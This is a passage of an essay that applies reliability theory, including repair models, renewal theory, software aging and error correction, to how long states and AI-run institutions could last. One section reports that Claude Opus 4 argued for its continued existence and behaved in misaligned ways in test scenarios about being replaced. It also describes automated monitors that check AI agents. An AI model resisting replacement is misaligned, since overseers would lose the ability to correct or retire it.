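*Cliophysics* (Cherif and Barley, 2010) looked for bathtub curves directly, using a database that scores how democratic or autocratic each country's government is and treating a change of regime as a failure. It fitted a separate Weibull distribution to the regime durations of each of 48 African countries, with an extra shape parameter that lets the hazard change direction. About 11 countries had a bathtub-shaped hazard, but in more than half the hazard rose to a single peak and then fell. The individual curves deserve little confidence because each has three parameters, and the paper's summary of durations covers only 295 regimes, at most about six per country on average. The paper also gives the number of single-peaked countries as 27 in one place and 24 in another.

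| Unit | Sample | Hazard rate as age increases | What counted as the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman emperors (Saleh) | 69 rulers, 43 violent deaths | Falls, levels off, rises to a peak in year 15, falls | Violent death |
| Premodern states (Scheffer and colleagues) | 324 states, and 291 polities in a second dataset | Rises for about 200 years, then level | Anything from a coup to the collapse of a society |
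| Ancient empires (Arbesman) | 42 empires | Constant | End of the empire |
| African regimes (Cherif and Barley) | 48 countries | Mostly single-peaked, bathtub in about 11 | Change of regime |
| Listed companies (Daepp and colleagues) | More than 25,000 firms | Roughly constant, lower in the first years | No more reported sales, often after a merger |

Selection and mixed populations could distort any of these curves. Mixing groups with different constant hazards can only make the average hazard fall with age, so mixing alone cannot explain the rise that Scheffer's team found, although it might explain the plateau that follows. Gaps in the historical record could explain both. Suppose every state faces the same constant hazard of 0.5% a year, and a state's chance of entering the record is 1 − e^(−t/50), where t is the number of years it lasted. The record then includes 18% of the states that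 lasted ten years and 98% of those that lasted two hundred. Among recorded states, the hazard appears to be 0.11% a year at age 10, 0.34% at age 50, 0.44% at age 100 and 0.49% at age 200, and then levels off, even though the true hazard never changes. To rule this out for real states, historians would need to know how many short-lived ones they have missed.

### How an institution could wear out

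If the rise is real, something must weaken states over a century or two. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they take effect. In reliability terms, the hazard rate is the rate of shocks multiplied by the chance that a shock is fatal. If a serious shock comes every twenty years on average, and each one destroys 2% of new states and 20% of two-hundred-year-old ones, the hazard rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, even though shocks still arrive at random and at the same average rate.

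Scheffer and colleagues suggest several reasons why the chance of a fatal outcome might grow. A state can exhaust the soil and forests that feed it. Wealth can collect in fewer hands, and institutions that extract it for an elite can build up resentment. Administration also becomes more complex. The team has not tested which of these, if any, causes the rise. Kemp develops some of the same themes in his book *Goliath's Curse*. According to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, the book treats autocracy and social complexity as apparent strengths that conceal weaknesses.

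Complexity might harm companies through what Daepp and colleagues describe as the liability of senescence. In this theory, an old firm accumulates rules and settled relationships with customers and suppliers until reorganising becomes very expensive. In a rival theory, the liability of obsolescence, firms improve with age by specialising, but this leaves them exposed when conditions change. The river boards of the first section, with their accumulated exemptions and watermill charters, could suffer from both. The roughly constant hazard of listed companies suggests that neither effect is strong over a few decades, or that some advantage of age offsets it.

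Competition within the elite gives a more definite timescale for wear-out. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates agrarian states whose populations grow until there are too few positions for everyone who expects one. The first states on a large plain take about 500 years to reach this crisis, but their successors take only about 200 because they start with larger populations. A new state in this model therefore inherits some of its predecessor's wear, which makes a change of government an incomplete repair. About 30% of the simulated states collapse in this way, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all collapse from within because few rivals can conquer them.

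Archaeology offers some independent evidence of weakening. A system that is losing resilience often recovers more slowly from small disturbances before it collapses, a pattern known as critical slowing down. Kemp reports that researchers have found it among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west. The Pueblo societies went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, an average of 195 years apart, and their populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks just before each crisis. This shows that deterioration came before collapse, but not that it followed a schedule set by the society's age. If decline were equally likely to begin in any year and then progressed quickly, the hazard of collapse would be almost constant.

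### Reform as repair

Unlike a wing spar, which can't close its own fatigue cracks, a state may be able to undo damage that built up over generations by cancelling debts, redistributing land or rewriting its constitution. Tim Lenton, another of the study's co-authors, says in a University of Exeter statement that some past societies came through crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it. If such reforms work, the time since an institution's last major reform may predict its end better than the time since its founding.

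Lenton's remark concerns societies that survived. Knowing how much reform helps would also require counting the societies that tried to reinvent themselves and collapsed anyway. Reform can itself be dangerous, because it threatens people who profit from the existing rules and may be strong enough to bring down the government.

The Roman Republic's transformation into an empire was arguably a reinvention that prolonged Roman power by centuries, but MOROS classifies such a change as an ending. Whether reinvention counts as repair or failure depends on what was supposed to last. A founder who wants particular values enforced for a million years needs a way to repair the institution without changing those values, and the states that lived longest by reinventing themselves are no precedent for that.

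### Which past causes would AI staff remove?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give four reasons why past governments were unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion. They do not present the list as complete, and they use it to support the limited claim that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability. The causes differ in whether they make the hazard rise with an institution's age, and in how much they would change if AI systems did the work of officials and soldiers.

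Foreign intervention has no fixed connection with age. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before it lost a world war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also destabilise a state by example. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that communist party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. AI staffing would not remove this cause. According to Forethought, a world government would, though Forethought only assumes that one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. The simulated empires that outgrew their rivals and then collapsed from within suggest that a world government would leave the internal causes of collapse in place.

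A leader's risk of dying depends much more on the leader's age than on the state's. A 300-year-old kingdom faces a succession about as often as a 30-year-old one, so succession resembles a recurring random shock more than wear-out. How much succession matters is uncertain. Caplan considers it by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, whereas an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. A small gain is to be expected, since many other things also end a dictator's rule. AI systems need not age or die, and an institution could keep copies of them in many places, but this removes the succession problem only if the AI systems hold power themselves. If they take orders from mortal people, someone must still inherit the right to give those orders, unless medicine also abolishes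 human ageing, which Forethought considers possible.

New technology can undermine an institution that doesn't adapt after its founding, and to that extent the hazard does rise with age. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. AI staff alone would not prevent such upheavals, and they might cause more of them by speeding up invention. Forethought expects the problem to end at technological maturity, when all major technologies have been invented. It could end earlier if one coalition were already dominant and had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, because an invention would then be unlikely to let a weak faction overtake it.

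AI staffing would affect rebellion more directly than the other causes on the list. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. If AI systems did those jobs and were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued the goals intended for them, a government would no longer depend on human supporters who might desert it. Forethought expects that alignment could be solved with enough time and effort, but acknowledges that nobody has solved it yet. The population could still revolt even if the government's forces stayed loyal. To rule that out, Forethought relies on the government being much more powerful than the population. Rebellion also fits the ageing of states better than the other causes do, since surplus elites and resentment over inequality can both build up over generations.

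Replacing human staff with aligned AI systems would remove the wear that comes from ambition, mortality and disloyalty, but some of the proposed mechanisms of ageing would remain. Exhausted soil would ruin a state whether people or machines administered it. Rules could also pile up in an AI civil service, perhaps faster than in a human one, if it granted exemptions more quickly than anyone reviewed them. The institution would still need some way to detect and reverse the damage that builds up in its rules and surroundings.

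## Can maintenance remove wear-out from a whole system?

Maintenance can keep a whole system from wearing out even though every part in it does. If the operator keeps replacing parts as they fail, the system soon holds a mix of old and new parts, and its failure rate levels off. But that rate may still be high, and it stays level only while the operator can keep replacing everything that ages.

### How much age a repair removes

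A perfect repair returns an item to the condition of a new one. A minimal repair gets it working again but leaves it as old as it was before it failed. Lindqvist notes that in practice a minimal repair usually means fixing or replacing a minor part of something larger. For example, replacing one tyre can get a bus running again, but it leaves the engine as worn as before.

Most repairs fall between perfect and minimal. In a model by Brown and Proschan, each repair is perfect with probability p and minimal otherwise. Kijima's models instead give the item a virtual age, which describes its condition rather than the time since it was made. A ten-year-old item with a virtual age of three years has the same hazard from then on as one that has run for three years from new without failing.

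Kijima proposed two rules for how a repair changes the virtual age, and *On the Decreasing Failure Rate property for general counting process* (2012) builds on both:

Type I: Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ + AₙXₙ

Type II: Vₙ = Aₙ(Vₙ₋₁ + Xₙ)

Vₙ is the virtual age just after the nth repair, and Xₙ is the time the item ran between the previous repair and the nth. Aₙ is the degree of repair, from 0 for the best possible repair to 1 for a minimal one. A type I repair can undo only the wear since the previous repair, whereas a type II repair can undo all the wear the item has accumulated.

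The same regular maintenance slows wear-out under type I and prevents it under type II. Suppose a mechanic services a part once a year and each service removes 80% of the wear it can reach. Under type I, the part's virtual age grows by 0.2 years every year, so it reaches 10 years after 50 years and keeps rising. Under type II, the virtual age just after each service settles at 0.25 years, and it never exceeds 1.25 years before the next. A river board that met every ten years to review only the exemptions granted since its last review would be following the type I rule.

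*A general approach to optimal imperfect maintenance activities of a repairable equipment* (2024) uses two age-reducing rules of this kind for planned maintenance and calls them much more realistic than either extreme. Lindqvist points out that the choice of rule makes no difference for an item with a constant hazard, because reducing its age does not change how often it fails.

### A thousand ageing parts with a steady failure rate

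A hypothetical system has 1,000 parts, all new on the first day, which fail independently. Each has a Weibull lifetime with a shape of 3 and a scale of 5 years. A part's hazard at age t years is therefore 0.024t² per year, and its mean life is 4.46 years. The table gives the approximate number of failures in selected years, depending on how the operator responds to each failure.

| Year of operation | Failures if the operator replaces each failed part | Failures if the operator makes only minimal repairs |
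|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 54 | 56 |
| 5 | 261 | 488 |
| 8 | 209 | 1,352 |
| 10 | 226 | 2,168 |

The choice between minimal repair and replacement hardly matters in the first two years, because few parts have failed. Under minimal repair, every part stays as old as the system. Each part's hazard rises from 0.096 a year at age 2 to 2.4 a year at age 10, when a typical part breaks down about every five months. With replacement, failures peak around the fifth year as the original parts fail, dip while most parts are new, and then settle at about 224 a year.

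The figure of 224 comes from the parts' mean life of 4.46 years. Each position in the system holds one part after another, so it uses about 224 parts in a thousand years, and a thousand positions use about 224 a year on average. Renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with repeated replacement, shows that the yearly rate converges to this average whatever the parts' initial ages.

The parts themselves still age. What stops changing is the mix. The share of sockets that hold a part of age a settles at S(a)/μ per year of age, where S is the survival probability and μ the mean life. Multiplying by the hazard and adding up over all ages gives the failure rate per socket:

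∫ h(a) S(a)/μ da = 1/μ

The product h(a)S(a) is the probability density of failing at age a, so it integrates to 1 for any hazard h(a). Old parts fail far more often than young ones, but their share of the system no longer grows.

R. F. Drenick proved a stronger result in *The Failure Law of Complex Equipment* (1960). As the number of parts increases, the intervals between failures of the whole machine approach an exponential distribution, almost regardless of how the individual parts age, so the failures look purely random. In the example, each socket has a failure about every four and a half years, while the system has one every 39 hours. The next failure nearly always comes from a different socket, so the time since the last failure is almost no help in predicting the next. The theorem requires that the parts fail independently and that no small group of them causes most of the failures.

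An engineer who saw only the system's log might conclude that nothing in the system wears out. This may be one reason Nowlan and Heap found so few complex aircraft items with a clear wear-out age.

The failure rate can level off even if some repairs are imperfect. If only one repair in ten replaces the part and the other nine are minimal, as in Brown and Proschan's model, the example system settles at about 1,040 failures a year, 4.6 times as many as before.

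If each breakdown has the same small chance of destroying the system, the hazard of the whole system ending also levels off. Maintenance has then removed the wear-out phase, but the random-failure phase remains. For a system with 224 breakdowns a year to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, no more than about one breakdown in 2.2 billion could be fatal.

### Replacing parts before they fail

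The operator can lower the failure rate well below 224 by replacing parts while they are young. If the operator replaces every part that reaches age two, about 6% of parts fail before then, and the average part serves for 1.97 years. The system uses about 508 parts a year, of which only 31 fail in service. These averages assume that replacement dates are scattered. If the operator installed all the parts on one day and replaced the survivors two years later, failures would at first alternate between about 8 in one year and 54 in the next.

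Early replacement works here because the hazard rises with age. The next table compares parts that all have a mean life of 4.46 years but age in different ways.

| Hazard of each part | Failures a year, replacing on failure | Failures a year, replacing at age two | All replacements a year, replacing at age two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises (shape 3) | 224 | 31 | 508 |
| Constant (shape 1) | 224 | 224 | 620 |
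| Falls (shape 0.5) | 224 | 560 | 916 |

Replacing working parts does not reduce failures when the hazard is constant. When the hazard is falling, failures rise by a factor of 2.5 because the operator keeps replacing proven parts with new ones that may be defective.

Carballo and colleagues prove a similar result for a system with a main unit and one standby. The system fails if the standby breaks down while the main unit is in the workshop. If the main unit's expected remaining life grows with age, as it does when its hazard falls, planned maintenance at any age shortens the system's expected life. In general, maintenance at age T lengthens it exactly when

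m(T) < a(1 − μ₂/μ₁)

Here m(T) is the main unit's expected remaining life at age T, and a is the expected life of a new one. The standby has to run for an average time of μ₁ during a repair and μ₂ during planned maintenance. If these times are equal, the right-hand side is zero, and maintenance never helps, however worn the unit is. If the main unit has a bathtub-shaped hazard, there is at most one threshold age, before which maintenance doesn't help and after which it always does.

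The same trade-off applies to the thousand parts. Replacing them at age two avoids about 193 failures a year but adds about 477 planned replacements. If planned replacements can also destroy the system, the policy reduces the total danger only when a planned replacement is less than about 40% as dangerous as a failure. The inequality gives the same threshold, because a two-year-old part has an average of 2.66 years left and a new one has 4.46.

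If a part has a bathtub-shaped hazard, restoring it to "as good as new" is the wrong goal because it returns the part to the early-failure phase. *Modeling Repairs of Systems with a Bathtub-Shaped Failure Rate Function* (2012) proposes a model in which a part is in its best condition at the end of that phase. In this model, a perfect repair moves an old part's virtual age back to that point and a very young part's virtual age forward to it. Burn-in is meant to reach the same condition.

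### What the escape from wear-out requires

The steady rate depends on every ageing part being replaceable. Suppose the system also contains a frame that nobody can replace, with a shape of 3 and a scale of 500 years. For a long time the frame will look like the most reliable part, since it has only a 0.1% chance of failing in the first 50 years. But its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.03%, and the system's chance can be no higher.

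A part may also be replaceable only in principle. Turyshev warns that an orbital data centre may contain nominally replaceable parts that the service robots cannot reach if its designers leave maintenance out of the original architecture. The clause that nobody on a river board dares to change is another such part, even if the board can legally amend it.

Maintenance also depends on someone noticing the faults. Suppose the operator replaces parts when they fail but overlooks 1% of failures and never finds them later. After a century, about a fifth of the sockets hold failed parts. Logged failures have fallen from 222 a year to about 177, because a failed part cannot fail again, so anyone who judged the system by its log would think it was improving. Replacing parts by age would also remove the failed ones, but only where someone had thought to put the part on the schedule.

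Repairs must introduce few or no new defects. If they introduced none, the operator could make wear-out failures as rare as desired by replacing parts more often. Replacing the parts every year instead of every two would cut failures to about 8 a year, and replacing them every six months would cut them to 2. But if each installation has a 1 in 200 chance of breaking the part immediately, yearly replacement gives about 13 failures a year and six-monthly replacement gives 12, mostly from botched installations. The best interval is then about eight months, with 11 failures a year, and replacing parts more often than that increases total failures. A faulty automatic repair could also damage many parts at once.

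Turyshev's model shows how demanding this requirement is at scale. His one-megawatt cluster needs roughly 400 replacements and upgrades a year, and he wants no more than 1 in 1,000 of them to need outside help after the robots have retried, changed tools and called in another robot. His goal for large facilities is about 1 in 10,000. If the workload grows in proportion to power, a gigawatt facility that met that goal would still have about 40 such cases a year, and its robots would need upkeep too.

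Finally, the operator needs a lasting supply of spares, energy and know-how. In the example system, replacing parts at age two prevents the most failures, but 10,000 spares would then last only 20 years, compared with about 45 if the operator replaced parts on failure.

Turyshev's cluster would receive about 6.6 tonnes of cargo a year, and he sizes its stock of spares for resupply every six months. Both the spares and the rockets that carry them come from Earth. So the cluster could avoid wear-out only while an industrial economy kept supplying it, and that economy also has parts that age and skills that people can lose. A river board can buy gauges from outside its valley, but an AI-enforced arrangement that covered the whole world would have no outside supplier, so it would have to maintain its own mines, power stations and chip factories.

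### How software ages

The computer scientist David Parnas argued in *Software Aging* (1994) that programs grow old, even though software might seem to meet some of these conditions better than any machine. An operator can copy a program exactly and almost for free, and the copy does not corrode. But Parnas argued that some programs age because their owners fail to adapt them as users' needs change. Others age because the programmers who adapt them do not understand the original design. Their changes conflict with it, and eventually nobody understands the result.

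Meir Lehman had earlier described the same dilemma in his laws of software evolution. A program in real use must keep changing or it becomes steadily less satisfactory, but its complexity increases as it changes unless someone works to reduce it.

Perfect repair is therefore possible for software but often useless, because reinstalling the original copy restores a program suited to the conditions at its release. A patch may fix a fault but make the program harder to change next time, leaving it effectively older than before the repair. In Kijima's terms, the degree of repair would then be greater than 1, which his models do not allow.

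Lehman's law applies only when nobody does the work of simplifying. AI systems might make that work easy enough to do continuously, but they also make it easier to change the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure does not measure how much of the new code simplifies existing code.

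A running program can also age while its code stays the same. It may fail to release memory it no longer needs, or small numerical errors may build up. In *Software Rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed periodically stopping such a program and restarting it from a clean state before it crashes. A restart is a perfect repair of the running process, but it does not fix the code, so the same faults immediately begin to accumulate again. Like other planned maintenance, restarting is worth doing only if the risk of a crash rises with running time and a planned stop does less harm than a crash.

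This kind of ageing also occurs in the programs that load a trained language model and answer users' requests. In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) tested six setups of this software, all with the same model, for 36 hours each. Memory use rose in all six, at rates from 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. Response times and error rates stayed almost level, so users would hardly have noticed. Even at the fastest rate, the leak would take about nine months to fill a gigabyte.

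Leak rates differed widely even though the model was the same, so Cotroneo and Cukic conclude that the fault lies in the surrounding software. A basic server leaked 103 kilobytes an hour under light traffic and 31 when overloaded, which suggests that memory use grows with elapsed time more than with the number of requests. They ran each setup only once, so the exact rates are uncertain, and 36 hours is too short to reveal slower kinds of ageing. The leaks still show why ageing is hard to detect, because an operator who watched only speed and errors would have judged all six systems healthy.

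AI systems that wrote their own maintenance software would not automatically avoid wear-out. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025), Santos, Andrade and Natella ran four applications written by language models under long workloads. Memory use rose in all four, and several became slower, with the fastest decline in more complex tasks such as image processing. Conventional software ages in a similar way. Regular restarts would probably contain the problem, as long as something reliable controls when they happen.

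### Who maintains AI systems now

People still direct the upkeep of AI systems, which includes patching the software around a model and eventually training its successor, but AI does a fast-growing share of the work. The nearest public measure of that share comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Campbell (2026) reports the company's September 2026 statement in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

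According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of measured work that Claude leads rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the highest level, an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. This is close to a definition of autonomous maintenance, and Anthropic said that Claude had not reached this level in any part of the work the company measured.

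The index has weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The index also covers only research and development, so it leaves out the technicians, power stations and chip factories the models depend on.

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion about autonomy after examining Anthropic's internal work for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November 2026 findings that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, but that there were signs fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly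 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

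Automation has gone further in detecting faults. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before execution and blocked roughly 21,000 of the month's billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. These counts include only what the monitors caught, so they don't show how many faults went unnoticed.

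Replacing a model also differs from replacing a pump because the model may resist. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced. The model argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when it had no other options it engaged in what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned behaviours. A maintenance plan that relies on swapping models therefore works only if the old model accepts the swap or cannot prevent it.

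Partly to reduce such behaviour, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of every model it has publicly released and of future models in significant internal use. The company still retires old models from service because the cost and complexity of running models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

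Stored weights are an unusually good spare part because an exact copy has not aged. Using them would still require working chips, compatible software and someone who knew how to run both. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so the promise does not extend past the company's end. If Anthropic had the ten-year half-life that Daepp and colleagues found among listed companies, it would have about a one in eight chance of still existing after thirty years. A company that bought Anthropic might well keep the files, but Anthropic has not named anyone who would be obliged to.

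## How far can redundancy and error correction lower the hazard?

A stored charter or trained model is a string of bits, which an operator can copy exactly. If the copies fail independently and someone repairs them promptly, a handful of copies can cut the hazard of losing them all far below the 1 in 10 million a year that a million-year arrangement needs. However, a fixed number of copies leaves a constant hazard, so the data will eventually be lost. It has a chance of lasting forever only if the number of copies keeps growing, though the growth can be extremely slow.

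### Voting and error-correcting codes

The simplest method is to keep an odd number of copies of each bit and go by the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each copy independently gives a wrong answer with probability p = 1%, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Five copies reduce this to 0.001% and seven to 0.00003%, so each extra pair cuts the error rate about thirtyfold. At p = 40%, the majority of three is still wrong 35% of the time, and if p is above 50%, voting is less reliable than using a single copy.

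Error-correcting codes give similar protection with less storage, because each check bit covers many data bits. Suppose an operator writes 16 bits in a four-by-four grid and gives every row and column a check bit that makes its number of ones even. If a data bit flips, one row and one column become odd, and the flipped bit is where they cross. The operator can therefore repair any single error with eight check bits, whereas keeping three copies would take 32 extra bits.

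Forethought relies on a more general result, the noisy-channel theorem. Under this theorem, a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of any error as small as desired, provided the message is long enough. If 1% of stored bits flip at random, the theoretical minimum is about 9% extra storage. Majority voting would require 23 copies of every bit for a 99% chance of recovering a whole petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits).

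Redundancy and error correction both need discrete values. If a memory cell should hold 0 or 1 and reads 0.97, the computer can restore it to exactly 1. Small slips in a dial that can be set anywhere add up, because each one looks like any other setting and can't be corrected. Forethought notes that almost all AI systems already run on discrete numbers.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

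If a single component counts the votes, the result can be no more reliable than that component. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) showed how a computer could avoid depending on any one component until the last step.

He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit, and each logic gate with many gates working side by side. He then inserted a small circuit, the restoring organ, into every bundle. In a simple version, each gate of the restoring organ reads three wires picked at random from the bundle and outputs their majority. If a fraction f of the wires is wrong and each gate fails with probability ε, the fraction of wrong wires afterwards is about

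ε + (1 − 2ε)(3f² − 2f³)

Suppose gates fail 1% of the time, and two bundles with 2% of their wires wrong enter a logic step. At most 5% of the output wires are wrong, 2% from each input and 1% from the gates. The restoring organ reduces this to 1.7%, which is below the 2% in each input, so errors do not build up from step to step. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) gives the same proportions for von Neumann's circuit, from under 5ε to under 2ε, where ε is the gate failure rate. But if gates fail more than one time in six, the formula shows every bundle moving towards half right and half wrong, which erases the bit.

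A bundle can still fail if too many of its wires happen to be wrong at once. With n wires, the chance of this falls roughly as e^(−cn), where c is a constant that depends on the gates. A computation of w operations has about w chances to fail this way, so the total risk is at most about w e^(−cn). To hold that risk steady as w grows, n has to grow only as the logarithm of w. Going from a billion operations to a billion billion at most doubles the bundle size. The total hardware work grows as w log w, which Forethought considers manageable even for huge computations.

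The final answer is harder to protect because it has to leave the machine on some wire, and the gate that drives that wire can always fail. As Gács explains, von Neumann's circuit gives the right output with a probability of 1 minus a small multiple of ε, however large the bundles are.

Researchers have used a related method with language models, which make far more mistakes per step than transistors do. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a test on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. A system that gets 1% of steps wrong should fail after about 100 steps, but this version of the puzzle takes more than a million. The researchers split the puzzle into minimal steps, took a vote among several answers at each step, and flagged suspect answers to reduce errors that the answers might share. The system completed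 the puzzle without a mistake.

If the errors were independent, nine votes per step would give about a 99% chance of getting a million steps right, and 13 votes would give a 98% chance for a billion. Voting suits the puzzle because every step has one correct answer, whereas a question about what an old charter requires in a new situation may not have one.

### A petabyte for a billion years

In reply to a reader's question, Finnveden estimated how much storage an institution would need to keep a petabyte intact for a billion years if it corrected errors by majority vote. He started from an error rate for computer memory that he had found online, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. In his scheme, the computer resets each bit once a day to the value that most of its copies hold, so an error becomes permanent only if most copies of the same bit flip on the same day.

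| Copies of each bit | Daily chance that the majority flips | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Only 0.4% of bits have never flipped |
| 3 | 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² = 6.8 × 10⁻²² | About 2 million permanent errors |
| 5 | 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ = 3.4 × 10⁻³² | 99.99% chance of no permanent error |

The last column is the daily chance multiplied by 3.65 × 10¹¹ days and, for the whole petabyte, also by 8 × 10¹⁵ bits.

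Voting within one building does not help if an earthquake destroys the building. Finnveden therefore assumed five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, or about one loss every three years. He thought this too pessimistic for a careful operator. If the operator replaces every lost copy within a day, the data disappear only when all five sites fail on the same day. The chance of this is 10⁻¹⁵ per day, which leaves a 99.96% chance of avoiding such a loss for a billion years. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes in all.

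Keeping five copies at every site protects the data when the sites cannot vote among themselves. On Finnveden's figures, only one site would be left on about two days in the billion years. A petabyte stored just once suffers about 120,000 bit flips a day, and on those days no other site could correct them.

The result depends on the following assumptions:

- **Error rate.** Bits go on flipping at the same rate for a billion years, which requires the operator to replace hardware before it ages. If the rate were ten times higher, the risk of a permanent error with five copies would rise from 0.01% to about 9%.
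- **Independent flips.** A flip in one copy does not make a flip in another more likely.
- **Daily correction.** The computer completes the vote every day and makes no errors of its own. Voting once a month would raise the risk to about 8.5%. Finnveden expected mistakes in the voting to be negligible, but allowed that preventing them might take somewhat more than five copies.
- **Independent sites.** No single event destroys all five.
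- **Prompt replacement.** The operator notices each lost site immediately and replaces it within a day. If this took a week, the chance of never losing all five sites would drop from 99.96% to 42%, although a sixth site would bring it back to 99.4%.
- **A working civilisation.** Electricity and new hardware remain available throughout.
- **Fixed content.** The goal is to preserve the stored text. Error correction does nothing about changes that come from processing the data correctly.

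The same reader asked whether an institution that spent 96% of its storage on redundancy could compete with others. Finnveden replied that protecting everything this way would be a serious handicap, but protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little storage. A good error-correcting code would reduce the storage needed further.

### A petabyte for a century

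In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2008) set a much easier target, a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte intact for a century. He argued that even if a system met it, no feasible experiment could confirm this in time to be useful.

Rosenthal imagined that each bit decays like a radioactive atom, with a constant small chance of flipping, and defined its half-life as the time by which it has a 50% chance of having flipped. His target requires a half-life of 100 years multiplied by 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 8 × 10¹⁷ years, which is about 60 million times the age of the universe. To test a system in one year, a buyer could fill a thousand copies of it with data and count the flipped bits. If the system only just met the target, there would be about seven by the half-life formula (he gives five). Chance could easily change that count to four or ten, and the computer checking the data would have to make fewer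 than one error in 10¹⁹ comparisons.

Buyers cannot use a manufacturer's mean lifetime figure to work out the hazard in the years that matter to them. Sun Microsystems claimed a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years for one of its products. Rosenthal points out that ten systems could have this average if three lost data in the first year, four lasted 2.4 million years and three lasted 4.8 million.

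Finnveden's five copies have a calculated half-life of about 6 × 10²⁸ years, far above Rosenthal's target, but the calculation assumes that errors are independent and the software has no faults. Rosenthal cites studies that found correlated failures in real storage, and others that found that every storage system they examined had bugs that could lose data. He concludes that such models give only a minimum rate of loss.

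Measurements support his caution. Researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes to its storage systems and checked the data over six months. About 1.2 bytes in every billion were permanently corrupted. Rosenthal calculates from this that the half-life was at most 200 million years, about a four-billionth of what his target requires. Most of the systems used RAID, which spreads data across several disks with added redundancy. Finnveden's starting rate, for memory with no protection, implies a half-life of about 130 million years. The two kinds of hardware differ, but CERN's redundancy had clearly produced far less gain than would be possible if errors were independent.

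*Keeping Bits Safe*, a later article that makes the same argument, adds practical difficulties. Copies do little good unless someone checks them regularly, and checking a petabyte within a month would fully occupy three one-gigabit network links. Finnveden's daily schedule would need about 90 links per petabyte. Every extra copy also costs money, which makes it more likely that funding for preservation will run out.

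Rosenthal's argument shows only that nobody could be sure beforehand that the data would survive, not that they would be lost. An operator could still learn something from near misses. If flips were independent, two of the five copies of the same bit would flip on the same day about once every 150 years in the whole petabyte. An operator who saw this every week would know that the flips were not independent, but a decade without one would do little to rule out a rare fault that could corrupt all five copies.

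### A very long time and for ever

With a constant hazard h, the probability of surviving for time t is e^(−ht). This falls towards zero as t grows, however small h is, so the probability of surviving forever is zero. Finnveden's five sites have a 99.96% chance of lasting a billion years without a simultaneous loss. The chance falls to 69% for a trillion years and under 3% for ten trillion.

For any chance of lasting for ever, the cumulative hazard has to stay finite. If qₜ is the chance of failing in year t after surviving until then, the chance of never failing is

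(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

This product is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total, assuming no single year brings certain failure. Because 1 − q is never more than e^(−q), an infinite total makes the product zero. If the total is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than a half. The chance of surviving until that year is positive, and the chance of failing afterwards is below 50%, so the product is above zero.

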